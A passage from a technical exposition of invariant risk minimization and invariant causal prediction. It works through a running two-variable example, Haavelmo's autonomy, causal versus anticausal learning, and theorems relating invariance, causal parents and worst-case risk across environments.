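| X₂ | 0.8 and −0.8 | 0.6 and −0.6 | none |
| X₁X₂ | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the squared loss (half the mean squared error, as before), the only invariant predictors are thus 0.5·X₁ and 0. The exact objective selects 0.5·X₁, which has the lower loss. Under the logistic loss, the formula from the proof gives log 3 · X₁, or about 1.1·X₁, instead of 0.5·X₁.

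ERM pools the environments, which gives X₂ an average error rate of 0.15. Its predictions are 0.889 for (1, 1) and −0.308 for (1, −1), with the signs reversed for the opposite inputs. The sign of the prediction always follows X₂. Now let X₂ have the wrong sign 90% of the time:

| Predictor | Loss, error rate 0.1 | Loss, error rate 0.2 | Loss, error rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.167 | 0.269 | 0.985 |
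| 0.5·X₁ | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

ERM now gets the sign right only 10% of the time, while 0.5·X₁ still gets it right 75% of the time.

A predictor that is calibrated in two environments with error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 is also calibrated at an error rate of 0.9. The probability of each combination of X₁, X₂ and Y is a linear function of the error rate, and 0.9 = 8 × 0.2 − 7 × 0.1, so each probability at 0.9 is eight times its value at 0.2 minus seven times its value at 0.1. Calibration requires the probability-weighted sum of Y − f(X) over cases with f(X) = α to be zero for every α. If this sum is zero in both training environments, it is also zero in the new one. The argument works for any error rate of X₂, and Kamath and colleagues prove that any two distinct environments of this kind determine the invariant predictors for all of them. Robust learning has a much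 weaker guarantee. A fixed predictor's risk at 0.9 is also eight times its risk at 0.2 minus seven times its risk at 0.1. Because the squared loss is never negative, a bound of M on both training risks guarantees only that the new risk is at most 8M. Both guarantees require that the environments differ only in the error rate of X₂.

### Other kinds of invariance

Other methods require different quantities to stay the same across environments, and the running example shows how they differ. The last two rows of this table refer to the predictors Ŷ = X₁ and Ŷ = X₂, and the other rows refer to X₁ and X₂ as features.

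| What must be the same at σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Average of Y given the feature (IRM) | yes | no |
| Whole distribution of Y given the feature | no | no |
| Distribution of the feature | no | no |
| Distribution of the feature given Y | no | yes |
| Risk | no | yes |
| Distribution of the error Y − Ŷ | no | yes |

X₂ passes the last three tests because X₂ = Y + η in both training environments, with the same distribution of η. The error of Ŷ = X₂ is −η, so its risk is 1 in both. Only the condition on the average of Y given the feature holds for X₁ but not for X₂.

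Matching the distribution of Φ(X) across environments neither implies nor follows from IRM's condition. In the two-bit example, X₂ has the same distribution in both environments, yet Φ = X₂ is infeasible. Koyama and Yamaguchi built a version of Colored MNIST in which matching distributions discards a useful feature. The images have a blue color channel that is either on or off, and how often it is on varies by environment. The label disagrees with the digit's class 25% of the time when the channel is off and 75% of the time when it is on. The digit is the only feature with a constant distribution, but the accuracy of a predictor that uses it alone can be as low as 25% in the worst environment. A predictor that uses both the digit and the blue channel can reach 75%.

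Conditional domain adaptation instead matches the distribution of Φ(X) given Y. If the labels are equally frequent in all environments, Bayes' rule turns this into a stronger condition than IRM's. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that it could solve Colored MNIST just as well. If label frequencies differ, the two conditions can conflict, and which one is appropriate depends on how the data arise:

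- Suppose that X is a copy of Y with 25% errors, and that the frequency of Y = 1 rises from 50% to 90%. The probability of X = 1 given Y = 1 stays at 75%, but the probability of Y = 1 given X = 1 rises from 75% to 96%. Φ = X satisfies the conditional matching requirement and violates IRM's.
- Suppose that Y is a copy of X with 25% errors, and that the frequency of X = 1 rises from 50% to 90%. Now the probability of Y = 1 given X = 1 stays at 75%, and the probability of X = 1 given Y = 1 rises to 96%. Φ = X satisfies IRM's requirement and violates the other.

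Arjovsky and colleagues extend the second case to inputs that can take any finite number of values. They conclude that for almost every pair of input distributions, conditional matching rules out every informative representation, even though the input itself satisfies IRM's condition.

A third alternative requires the whole distribution of Y given Φ(X) to be invariant, so Y is independent of the environment given the features. For binary labels this is the same as IRM's condition, because the average determines the distribution. Lopez-Paz accordingly describes IRM as a conditional independence requirement when it uses the cross-entropy loss and unrestricted classifiers. For regression, IRM's condition is strictly weaker, as Patel notes. In the running example, the average of Y given X₁ is X₁ in both environments, but the variance of Y given X₁ is 10 in one and 20 in the other. Koyama and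 Yamaguchi adopt the stronger condition and leave out two benchmark problems that violate it.

Tang and Liu call invariance of the conditional expectation the minimal requirement among invariant learning methods. This is correct for methods that constrain the distribution of Y given the features, but not for those that match Φ(X) or Φ(X) given Y, or for the methods in the table's last two rows. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) describes one method that requires equal risks and another that requires identically distributed errors. Both requirements make sense when the noise in Y is constant, and they can then exclude predictors that IRM would allow. The same paper notes that more sets of variables may satisfy IRM's weaker condition, so finding the causal parents takes stronger assumptions.

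If the joint distribution of Y and Φ(X) had to be invariant, each invariant predictor would have the same risk in every environment. IRM's condition allows the risk to vary, so one invariant predictor can have lower risk than another in training but higher risk in the worst case. But Kamath and colleagues consider joint invariance too strict for many problems, since no representation can satisfy it when the distribution of Y changes across environments.

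### Covariate shift: when the constraint costs nothing

Under covariate shift, the distribution of X changes between environments while the distribution of Y given X stays the same. E[Y | X] is then invariant, so by the equivalence, the identity representation is feasible. Its classifier w(x) = E[Y | X = x] has the lowest risk of any predictor in every environment, and therefore the lowest summed risk. ERM over all functions also finds this predictor, so adding the constraint does not change the solution.

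Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, extend the comparison to finite data. They prove similar bounds on the number of examples that ERM and IRM need under covariate shift, with neither method clearly better. They also built a variant of Colored MNIST in which biased selection links color to the label without changing the distribution of the label given the image. ERM and IRM performed similarly on this variant, but IRM did much better on three others in which that distribution changes.

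The agreement depends on the model being able to represent E[Y | X]. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example Y = X², where X is Gaussian with mean 0 and a variance that depends on the environment. The conditional expectation is X² in every environment, but the only invariant rule of the form Ŷ = aX is Ŷ = 0.

They also suggest that covariate shift is common in practice, which would help explain ERM's success. When people label photographs, the label depends on the image, and annotators in different environments probably label the same image similarly. They contrast this with predicting a tumor biopsy result from an X-ray, where the image does not produce the label and the relation between the two may change from one hospital to the next.

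## Invariant mechanisms and invariant causal prediction

In the running example, the stable feature X₁ is also the causal parent of Y. IRM rests on the idea that these two properties are linked, because the mechanism that produces a variable tends to stay the same when other parts of the system change, while other statistical relations often do not.

### From autonomy to invariance under intervention

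In 1944, the economist Trygve Haavelmo explained this idea with a car. Speed tests on a flat, dry road can establish an accurate relation between the pressure on the gas pedal and the car's top speed. The relation is good enough for driving, but it doesn't explain how the engine works, and it may fail as soon as any part of the car changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold. Haavelmo called such laws highly autonomous, a term borrowed from the economist Ragnar Frisch. A relation is more autonomous if it holds under more of the possible changes to the system. A relation derived by combining several others is usually less autonomous than any of them, because it depends on them all.

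The regressions in the running example differ in just this way. Let X₁, ε and η have variances a, b and c.

| Regression of Y on | Coefficients | Variances that can change without affecting them |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | a, b and c |
| X₁ and X₂ | c/(b + c) and b/(b + c) | a |
| X₂ | (a + b)/(a + b + c) | none |

Haavelmo also distinguished autonomy from observed constancy. A relation can look constant in the data only because nothing it depends on has changed yet.

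Autonomy is part of the definition of a structural equation model. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) connects Haavelmo's autonomy with what Judea Pearl calls modularity, which means that an intervention replacing one equation leaves the others unchanged.

The philosopher James Woodward uses the same property to explain what causation is. He calls a generalization invariant if it relates changes in one variable to changes in another and would continue to hold under interventions. The first condition excludes the rule that always predicts 0, which IRM's constraint allows. An intervention on X may affect Y only through X. For example, falling air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings storms. If a randomizing device sets the dial, the reading no longer correlates with storms, so it is not a cause of them. But if an experimenter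 sets the dial to match the air pressure, the correlation persists, and that action does not count as an intervention. Intervention is therefore itself a causal notion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* points out, so the account can clarify causal claims but cannot reduce them to non-causal ones.

### Causal and anticausal prediction

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) asked how causal structure affects machine learning. They assume that the mechanism that turns a cause into an effect contains no information about how the cause is distributed. If the input X causes the target Y, a change in the distribution of X should therefore amount to covariate shift. One of their examples is predicting how cells splice genetic sequences. The sequences differ between species, but the splicing mechanism may be much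 the same.

In anticausal prediction, the target causes the input. A person who intends to write a 7 produces an image of a 7, so the digit causes the pixels. Here the distribution of X given Y is stable, while the distribution of Y given X shifts with how often each digit appears. The running example contains both directions, since X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect.

The assumption also implies that the value of semi-supervised learning, which supplements labeled examples with unlabeled inputs, depends on the causal direction. Unlabeled inputs reveal only the distribution of X, so they should be useless when X is the cause but may help when X is the effect. Schölkopf and colleagues found support for this prediction in results from three earlier studies, and *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports similar results for language processing. These results are evidence that mechanisms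 and their inputs are independent, but they do not directly test whether mechanisms stay the same across environments.

*Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), a retrospective, traces the work to the intuition that classifiers built on causal mechanisms should be robust. But many classifiers turned out to predict causes from effects, which is a problem for any method that keeps only the causal parents of Y. In handwritten digit recognition, for example, if the digit causes the pixels, no pixel is a parent of the label, so such a method has no pixels left to use. Arjovsky and colleagues instead treat the label as an effect of the image. Which view is right depends on whether the label records the writer's intention or an annotator's reading.

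### How invariant causal prediction works

ICP turns the invariance of mechanisms into a statistical procedure. Peters and colleagues assume that some set S* of input variables satisfies the same linear equation in every environment:

Y = μ + Xγ + ε,

where γ is nonzero only for the variables in S*. The noise ε must be independent of those variables and have the same distribution in every environment. The distribution of X may change in any way. The causal parents of Y satisfy this assumption if all the variables are observed and the environments result from interventions on variables other than Y. Nobody needs to know which variables the interventions affected.

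The procedure has four steps:

1. List every subset of the input variables, including the empty set.
2. For each subset, test whether the regression of Y on it has the same coefficients and the same residual distribution in all environments.
3. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject at a chosen level α, such as 5%.
4. Return the variables that belong to every subset kept.

Peters and colleagues offer two versions of the test. One fits the regression to all environments but one and checks whether its errors in the held-out environment are as large as expected under invariance. The other, which is faster, fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the means and variances of the residuals between environments.

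The final step makes a guarantee possible. If the test keeps S*, the variables common to all the subsets kept must lie in S*. The test wrongly rejects S* with probability at most α, so the output contains only variables from S* with probability at least 1 − α. Only the test of S* has to be right, so no correction for the number of subsets is necessary. A similar argument gives confidence intervals for the coefficients.

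The guarantee allows ICP to return too few variables, or none. With only one environment, for example, the empty set satisfies the hypothesis, so ICP normally returns nothing. More environments can only enlarge the set of variables that ICP could identify with unlimited data. For linear Gaussian models, Peters and colleagues prove that any of the following is enough to identify all the causal parents, given ordinary observational data as one environment:

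- For each input variable, there is an environment in which an intervention sets that variable alone to a value other than its usual mean.
- For each input variable, there is an environment in which an intervention rescales or shifts the noise of that variable alone.
- One further environment rescales or shifts the noise of all the input variables at once, by independent random amounts.

Even one intervention on a single parent is enough for almost all coefficient values if every other parent directly affects that parent.

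The condition on the mean in the first case matters because effects can cancel. Suppose that Y = A + B + ε and B = −A + ν, where A and ν have the same distribution with mean 0. Setting either A or B to 0 does not change the distribution of Y, so the empty set passes the test and ICP finds neither parent.

In simulations across 100 settings, ICP kept its rate of false selections at or below 5%, while every competing method had a rate of at least 40% in some settings. ICP was best at recovering the exact set of parents in 23 settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, which exploits non-Gaussian noise.

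Peters and colleagues also applied ICP to the activity of 6,170 yeast genes. They used 160 samples of ordinary yeast as one environment and drew the other from 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. For each target gene, they excluded the strain without that gene, because deleting it intervenes on Y. Since even 30 variables have over a billion subsets, they preselected ten candidate causes per target and tested only subsets of up to three.

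### ICP on the running example

The running example violates ICP's assumption because the variance of ε differs between the environments. The table below shows the result for each subset with unlimited data. It also includes a variant in which the variance of ε stays at 10 and only the variance of X₁ rises from 10 to 20.

| Subset | Residual variances, original example | Kept? | Residual variances, variant | Kept? |
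|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20 and 40 | no | 20 and 30 | no |
| X₁ | 10 and 20 | no | 10 and 10 | yes |
| X₂ | 0.952 and 0.976 | no | 0.952 and 0.968 | no |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.909 and 0.952 | no | 0.909 and 0.909 | yes |

In the original example, the regression on X₁ has a slope of 1 in both environments, but ICP rejects it because the residual variance doubles. It also rejects the other subsets and returns the empty set. Peters and colleagues regard this as a safe failure, since an empty set contains no false causes.

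But that argument assumes a test powerful enough to reject every false hypothesis. With 100 examples from each environment, the test usually detects the doubled variance and rejects the empty set and X₁, but the differences in the last two rows are too small to detect. ICP then typically keeps only the two subsets that contain X₂, so it returns X₂ as a cause of Y when it is an effect. The coverage guarantee does not apply because no subset satisfies the assumption behind it.

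Peters and colleagues suggest an extension for cases where Y's own mechanism changes in a few environments. It keeps any subset that passes the test after a limited number of environments are dropped. This does not help with two environments, because dropping one leaves nothing to compare.

### What IRM keeps and what it changes

IRM keeps ICP's central idea of looking for a relation with Y that stays the same across environments. However, it requires only the conditional mean to stay the same, rather than the whole residual distribution, which is why it can use X₁ in the original example.

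IRM also drops the assumption that the causes are among the observed variables. Suppose that X₁ is the cause, but the data contain only the sum A = X₁ + X₂ and the difference B = X₁ − X₂. No subset of A and B isolates X₁, but the representation (A + B)/2 equals it. IRM therefore optimizes over representations instead of searching through subsets. This avoids listing the subsets, although the optimization is also hard.

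Arjovsky and colleagues see another advantage in this change: they expect IRM to return an approximately invariant predictor when the data are only approximately invariant, whereas a hypothesis test either rejects a subset or keeps it. This is plausible for a version with a smooth penalty, but the exact objective also has a sharp threshold. If the slope on X₁ were 1 in one environment and 1.001 in the other, Φ = X₁ would be infeasible.

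ICP and IRM also handle multiple invariant solutions differently. In the variant above, both X₁ alone and the pair X₁ and X₂ pass ICP's test, and ICP returns only their intersection, X₁. IRM's exact objective selects the solution with the lower summed risk. The identity representation is feasible because the best coefficients are 1/11 for X₁ and 10/11 for X₂ in both environments. Its summed risk is 1.82, compared with 20 for Ŷ = X₁. IRM therefore selects a predictor that relies mostly on X₂ and fails if an intervention sets X₂ to 1,000.

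When the environments are too similar, ICP returns fewer variables, so a user can see that the data did not settle the question. IRM always returns a predictor and, without ICP's confidence statement, gives no indication of whether the environments were diverse enough to rule out X₂.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether the conditional mean is the right quantity to hold fixed. In a discussion recorded in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Haavelmo suggested that a parameter might stay the same while the expected value of y given x changed. Another participant asked what an equation with that parameter could describe other than that expected value.

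Haavelmo's distinction between a mechanism and a regression matters when X and Y have a hidden common cause. Let X = H + Z and Y = X + H + ε, where H is unobserved and H, Z and ε are independent with mean 0. H and ε have variance 1, and Z has variance 1 in one environment and 3 in the other. The coefficient of X in the mechanism of Y is always 1, but the slope of the regression of Y on X is 1.5 in the first environment and 1.25 in the second. IRM's condition therefore rules out Φ = X, and the only linear predictor left is 0.

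Peters and colleagues describe a version of ICP for such cases. It looks for coefficients γ for which Y − Xγ has the same distribution in all environments, without requiring this remainder to be independent of X. Here only γ = 1 meets this condition, so the method correctly identifies X as a cause. However, ordinary regression no longer finds γ, and for general interventions they offer only a grid search, which requires computation that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

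### Invariance without a causal graph

Arjovsky and colleagues argue that invariance is the more widely applicable notion, because some problems have no obvious causal graph. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates pressure, volume, amount of gas and temperature. It holds across a wide range of experiments, but it is hard to say which quantity causes which. Images pose a similar problem because pixels do not cause one another. The causal relations are between the objects that the camera recorded. A method that looks for invariant relations can start from the pixels without a graph.

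Lopez-Paz goes further and reads IRM as a model of scientific inquiry, starting from the philosopher Robert Nozick's definition of an objective fact as one that is invariant under all admissible transformations. In special relativity, for example, an object's length depends on the observer's motion, but the space-time interval between two events does not. In this reading, the environments correspond to Nozick's transformations, Φ to the mathematical representation, w to the invariant entity, and w∘Φ to the resulting theory.

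The parallel is incomplete because Nozick's scientists revise the list of admissible transformations as they learn more, whereas the exact objective takes the training environments as given. Lopez-Paz acknowledges that there is no general recipe for choosing them, and quotes Woodward's remark that a claim that a relation is invariant is incomplete until one specifies the changes under which it is invariant.

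The main objection to doing without a causal model is that the data can show invariance across the training environments, but not which changes to expect next. In the variant with a changing X₁, the regression on both variables is just as invariant as the regression on X₁. We know from the equation X₂ = Y + η that the regression on both would fail if X₂'s mechanism changed, which is the reason to distrust it. Similarly, the gas law does not determine whether heating a gas will raise its pressure or its volume, because that depends on whether the container is rigid.

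Arjovsky and colleagues use a structural equation model to define the set of all environments, although their linear theorem does not require a causal graph. Arjovsky also states that out-of-distribution generalization is impossible without assumptions about the task. Haavelmo had reached a similar conclusion about autonomous relations, and called finding them an art that takes factual knowledge as well as intuition.

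Even dividing a single dataset into environments takes some causal knowledge. Peters and colleagues show that one may split the data by any variable that Y does not affect, such as one that precedes it in time. Splitting by an effect of Y can destroy the invariance. For example, if one splits the data with σ² = 10 by the sign of X₂, the average of Y among cases with X₁ = 0 is about 2.4 in one half and −2.4 in the other, so IRM would reject Φ = X₁.

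## When the invariant predictor is the causal one and has the lowest worst-case risk

Arjovsky and colleagues claim that three properties coincide: being invariant across all environments, having the lowest worst-case risk, and predicting from the causal parents of Y alone. If they are right, a learner can search the data for evidence of invariance and get the other two properties as well. The claim depends on which environments "all" includes.

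### Valid interventions

The set of all environments starts from a structural equation model of the inputs and Y, and contains every distribution that a valid intervention on this model can produce. An intervention is valid if it meets three conditions:

1. The causal graph stays acyclic, so no variable becomes its own cause, directly or through others.
2. The expected value of Y given its causal parents stays as it was.
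3. The variance of Y given its causal parents stays within a finite range.

The second condition is needed because no predictor could cope with arbitrary changes to the equation of Y. Peters and colleagues assumed that this equation does not change at all. The second condition is weaker and also allows the noise level to change, as it does from σ² = 10 to σ² = 20 in the running example. The third condition keeps the worst-case risk finite. One could drop it by subtracting a baseline from the risk in each environment.

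In the thesis, Arjovsky considers replacing the second condition with a stricter one that fixes the causal graph and allows interventions only on variables other than Y. This would exclude interventions that add an arrow to the graph, for example by rerouting a fluid from one city to another. The existing definition allows an intervention to set any input to a constant, replace it with noise or make it a copy of another variable. The model also assumes that its noise variables are independent of one another, which excludes hidden common causes.

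### Why invariance across all environments implies the causal predictor

The IRM paper states the three-way claim without a proof. Arjovsky proves a version of it in Theorem A.1 of his thesis, for interventions that may replace any equation except the one for Y. Let Ψ(x) be the average value of Y that its equation produces when the inputs equal x. Ψ is the causal predictor, and it depends only on the causal parents of Y.

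Suppose that w∘Φ is invariant across all environments.

1. Take any input x, and consider the environment in which an intervention holds every input variable at its value in x.
2. The inputs are constant there, so they carry no information about Y. The best prediction is the average of Y, which is Ψ(x) because the mechanism of Y still operates on the parents.
3. Since w is optimal in this environment too, w(Φ(x)) = Ψ(x).
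4. This holds for every x, so w∘Φ and Ψ are the same function.

In the running example, suppose an intervention sets X₁ to 3 and X₂ to 1,000. Y then averages 3, so an invariant predictor must output 3 for this input. This environment also rules out always predicting 0, which is invariant across the two training environments but not across all environments.

The argument uses a separate environment for every possible input x, in which an experimenter controls all the input variables at once. With data from all these experiments, one could read off Ψ(x) without IRM. So the theorem characterizes the full set of environments but gives no method for learning Ψ from a few of them.

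Conversely, if Φ keeps exactly the causal parents, the second condition makes the conditional expectation of Y given Φ(X) the same in every environment, so Ψ is invariant.

### Worst-case risk: one direction holds, the other can fail

To show that Ψ has the lowest worst-case risk, let r(x) be its expected loss when an intervention holds the inputs at x. In any environment, the risk of Ψ is an average of r over the inputs that occur there, so it cannot exceed the largest value of r. Let x̄ be a point where r is largest. The proof assumes a compact input space and a continuous Ψ so that such a point exists. In the environment that holds the inputs at x̄, Ψ predicts the average of Y, and no other predictor has a lower risk. Every other predictor therefore has a worst-case risk at least as high as that of Ψ.

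The converse, that a predictor with the lowest worst-case risk must be the causal one, does not follow. Theorem A.1 avoids this problem by requiring, as part of its third property, that w be optimal in every environment. But that requirement is the definition of invariance, so the last step of the proof is immediate and doesn't use the worst-case risk.

Worst-case risk alone does not identify the causal predictor. For example, let X₁ be the only cause of a label Y that is 0 or 1, and let Y = 1 have probability 0.5 when X₁ = 0 and 0.9 when X₁ = 1. The causal predictor outputs these probabilities. Its mean squared error is 0.25 when X₁ = 0 and 0.09 when X₁ = 1, so its worst-case risk is 0.25, which occurs in an environment where X₁ is always 0. A rule that always predicts 0.5 ignores X₁ but has the same worst-case risk, because it misses every label by 0.5 and so has a risk of 0.25 in every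 environment.

This cannot happen in the running example, because the noise in Y can reach its largest variance at any input. If that variance is 20 and an intervention holds the inputs at x, a predictor v has risk 20 + (v(x) − x₁)². This risk exceeds 20 unless v(x) = x₁, so Ŷ = X₁ is the only optimal predictor.

### How freely the other variables must be able to change

The proof relies on interventions that stop Y from influencing any input. Under weaker interventions, the causal predictor can lose its advantage. Suppose X₁ may change in any way and ε may have any variance up to 20, but X₂ = Y + η + b, where b is a constant between −B and B. X₂ still depends on Y, and only the offset b changes.

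Because X₁ can be arbitrarily large, a linear rule needs coefficients that add up to 1, so it has the form (1 − α)X₁ + αX₂. Its error is (1 − α)ε − αη − αb, and its worst-case risk is

20(1 − α)² + α²(1 + B²),

which is smallest at α = 20/(21 + B²).

| Largest offset B | Best weight on X₂ | Worst-case risk of the best rule | Worst-case risk of Ŷ = X₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.952 | 0.952 | 20 |
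| 3 | 0.667 | 6.67 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.165 | 16.7 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 19.96 | 20 |

For every finite B, some rule that uses X₂ has lower worst-case risk than the causal predictor, although the advantage shrinks as B grows. Someone who knows that X₂ can only drift a little should use it. Discarding X₂ entirely is justified only if its offset is unbounded or an intervention can break its link with Y.

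### A minimax theorem without a causal graph

*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion about worst-case risk without assuming a causal model. It calls a set S of input variables invariant if the whole distribution of Y given the variables in S is the same in every environment. Let f_S be the predictor that outputs the average of Y given those variables. Let 𝒫 be the set of all distributions that have this same conditional distribution of Y and have densities with respect to a common product measure. The paper proves that f_S has the lowest worst-case squared error over 𝒫 among all continuous predictors.

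The proof compares f_S with an arbitrary rival f:

1. Take any distribution Q in 𝒫.
2. Construct a partner P that keeps the joint distribution of Y and the variables in S, but makes the remaining variables independent of them.
3. P also belongs to 𝒫. Under P the remaining variables are useless, so f has at least as large an error as f_S.
4. The error of f_S is the same under P as under Q, because it involves only Y and the variables in S.

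So for every distribution, there is another in which the rival predictor's error is at least as large as f_S's error in the first. For example, suppose that σ² = 20 in the running example and S contains only X₁. Making X₂ independent of the other variables, while keeping its variance at 41, raises the ERM predictor's risk from 0.96 to about 73.6. The risk of Ŷ = X₁ stays at 20.

The theorem requires much less than the complete experiments in Theorem A.1. Each environment only needs a partner in which the variables outside S carry no extra information. However, the proof does not require S to consist of causes, which matters when there are several invariant sets.

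In the variant of the running example where only X₁ changes, for instance, both {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} are invariant. The theorem applies to each, but with a different 𝒫:

- For {X₁}, 𝒫 includes distributions in which X₂ is always 1,000. The best predictor is X₁, with a risk of 10.
- For {X₁, X₂}, 𝒫 excludes those distributions. The best predictor is (X₁ + 10X₂)/11, with a risk of 0.909.

If the mechanism of X₂ never changes, the second predictor is invariant across all environments that can occur, and its worst-case risk is one eleventh of the causal predictor's. Similarly, a symptom that always follows a disease in the same way is a good basis for diagnosis even though it does not cause the disease. Arjovsky acknowledges that the equivalence holds only if all interventions that do not affect Y are possible, and that with fewer interventions the causal predictor may be one of many invariant ones.

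Rojas-Carulla and colleagues deliberately exploit stable effects. Their method selects the set with the lowest validation error among those that pass a test of invariance. In simulations with identically distributed environments, it kept all the inputs. When the training environments included interventions on some non-causal inputs, it excluded those inputs in most of the 100 repetitions but usually kept the others. They acknowledge the risk that only some of these sets stay invariant in the test environment, and that it is impossible to tell which from the training data.

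The case for invariant predictors also rests on their expected error. In a model where X₂ = γY + η and each environment draws its own γ at random, the invariant predictor's expected error in a new environment is no higher than that of a regression on the pooled data, provided γ averages zero. If γ has a nonzero average, this is guaranteed only when γ varies enough.

Real data give some support to this picture. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues used the yeast data to predict a gene's activity in a strain that lacked one of the predictor genes and had been withheld from training. Pooled regression predicted well in the 39 problems where the deleted gene was a cause of the target. It did poorly in 269 others, where the deleted gene was strongly correlated with the target but not a cause, and predicting the target's mean worked comparatively well there. Their invariant-set method gave reasonable predictions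 in both groups. On a dataset about schools, however, it did no better than pooling, which they attribute to small differences between the environments.

### Hidden common causes

Hidden common causes separate the three properties in a different way. In the earlier example, X = H + Z and Y = X + H + ε, where H is unobserved and H and ε have variance 1. If an intervention holds X at x, the mean of Y is x, so by the argument of Theorem A.1, only Ŷ = X could be invariant across all environments. But without an intervention, when Z has variance 1, the mean of Y is 1.5x among cases with X = x. No predictor can match both means, so none is invariant.

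The causal predictor, Ŷ = X, nevertheless has the lowest worst-case risk. Its error is H + ε, which has variance 2 in every environment, and no predictor can do better when an intervention holds X constant. But the exact objective excludes this predictor if the training environments include ordinary observational data of this kind.

In four of their eight simulated linear setups, Arjovsky and colleagues introduce model misspecification through a ten-dimensional hidden variable that influences the causes, the effects and Y. With 1,000 examples from each of three training environments, IRMv1 recovered the causal and non-causal weights more accurately than ERM and ICP in all eight setups. This suggests that the practical method can tolerate some hidden confounding, but the equivalence still fails under such confounding, even with unlimited data.

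### Interventions on Y itself

The definition of a valid intervention excludes any change in the expected value of Y given its parents. To see what depends on this, suppose that an intervention adds a constant c to Y, so that Y = X₁ + ε + c, while X₂ = Y + η remains intact. The risk of Ŷ = X₁ rises to σ² + c². A rule (1 − α)X₁ + αX₂ has the error

(1 − α)(ε + c) − αη.

If c can be arbitrarily large, only α = 1 keeps the risk bounded. The best linear rule is then Ŷ = X₂, which has a risk of 1 in every environment because X₂ moves along with Y. Unlike in the original example, the reliable predictor here is the effect rather than the cause.

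Here, the rule with the lowest worst-case risk is Ŷ = X₂, which is not causal. It is not invariant either, because the best slope on X₂ still varies with σ². A user of IRM therefore needs reason to believe that future changes will affect the inputs and not the mechanism of Y.

### Two invariant predictors, and the wrong choice

Even if the training environments are enough to identify exactly which predictors are invariant everywhere, the exact objective can choose the wrong one. Kamath and colleagues construct an example with two inputs, X₁ and X₂, that take the values −1, 0 and 1, and a label Y that is −1 or 1. X₁ takes each value with probability ⅓. X₂ is 0 with probability ⅓ + 2θ, and −1 or 1 with probability ⅓ − θ each. The parameter θ varies between environments and lies between −1/6 and ⅓.

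The average label given both inputs is 0.3(X₁ + X₂) plus a correction that depends on θ. They choose the correction so that it averages to zero given X₁ alone and also given X₂ alone. In every environment, therefore,

E[Y | X₁] = 0.3X₁ and E[Y | X₂] = 0.3X₂.

Both 0.3X₁ and 0.3X₂ are invariant predictors. Kamath and colleagues prove that almost any two or more training environments are enough to identify all the invariant predictors correctly, and that none of these predictors uses both inputs.

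For an invariant predictor f, the squared loss (half the mean squared error) is ½(1 − E[f²]), because E[Y²] = 1 and E[Y·f] = E[f²]. X₁² averages ⅔, so the loss of 0.3X₁ is ½(1 − 0.06) = 0.47. X₂² averages ⅔ − 2θ, so the loss of 0.3X₂ is 0.47 + 0.09θ.

| θ | How often X₂ = 0 | Loss of 0.3X₁ | Loss of 0.3X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 3% | 0.47 | 0.4565 |
| −0.05 | 23% | 0.47 | 0.4655 |
| 0.15 | 63% | 0.47 | 0.4835 |
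| 0.30 | 93% | 0.47 | 0.497 |

If the upper two rows are the training environments, the summed loss is 0.94 for 0.3X₁ and 0.922 for 0.3X₂, so the exact objective selects 0.3X₂. But the loss of 0.3X₂ approaches 0.5 as θ approaches ⅓, which is no better than always predicting 0. Adding training environments with negative θ would not change the choice.

The relation between X₂ and Y is the same in every environment, but how often X₂ equals 0 varies. When X₂ is 0, it gives no information about the label, and the predictor 0.3X₂ has a loss of 0.5, compared with 0.455 otherwise. The predictor's risk is therefore lower in training environments with few zeros than in environments where zeros are common.

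A bound in Arjovsky's thesis gives conditions that would rule this out. Suppose that the loss never exceeds C, and that the distribution of Y given the features differs between any two environments by at most δ in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event). If the expected training loss is at most r for every value of the features, the risk in any environment is at most r + Cδ. In the example δ is zero, but r must be at least the expected loss at the worst value of the feature. This is 0.5 for both predictors, so the bound is the same for both. The exact objective instead compares averages over the training environments, and an average can rise if difficult cases become more common.

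The differences in loss in this example are small, at most 0.03, but the underlying problem is common. For example, a medical test can be equally reliable in two hospitals but inconclusive for many more patients in one of them.

The example does not contradict Theorem A.1, because its environments do not include experiments that hold both inputs fixed. It also fits two causal stories: X₁ may cause Y, with X₂ an effect whose mechanism changes, or the roles may be reversed. In the second story, the causal predictor is 0.3X₂, which has the higher worst-case risk over these environments.

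### The parents as the smallest invariant set

Patel describes exactly which sets of variables are invariant when no environment intervenes on the mechanism of Y. Like Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, Patel requires the whole distribution of Y given the set to stay the same. The result needs two conditions on the environments:

- Descendant activation: for every set that contains a descendant of Y (a direct or indirect effect), the distribution of Y given the set differs between some two environments.
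- Parent activation: the same is true of every set that lacks at least one causal parent of Y.

Under these conditions, a set is invariant exactly when it contains all the parents of Y and none of its descendants. The set of parents is the smallest such set, but there are usually others.

The larger sets are harmless for prediction. Let the variant with constant noise in Y also contain a variable X₀ that is a cause of X₁ and affects Y only through it. Both {X₁} and {X₀, X₁} are invariant. Once X₁ is known, X₀ provides no further information about Y, so a regression on both variables gives X₀ a coefficient of 0. The set has grown, but the predictor is still X₁. In general, a variable in a structural model is independent of its non-descendants given its parents, so

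E[Y | parents, Z] = E[Y | parents]

for any non-descendant Z. This is why a unique invariant predictor is compatible with many invariant sets.

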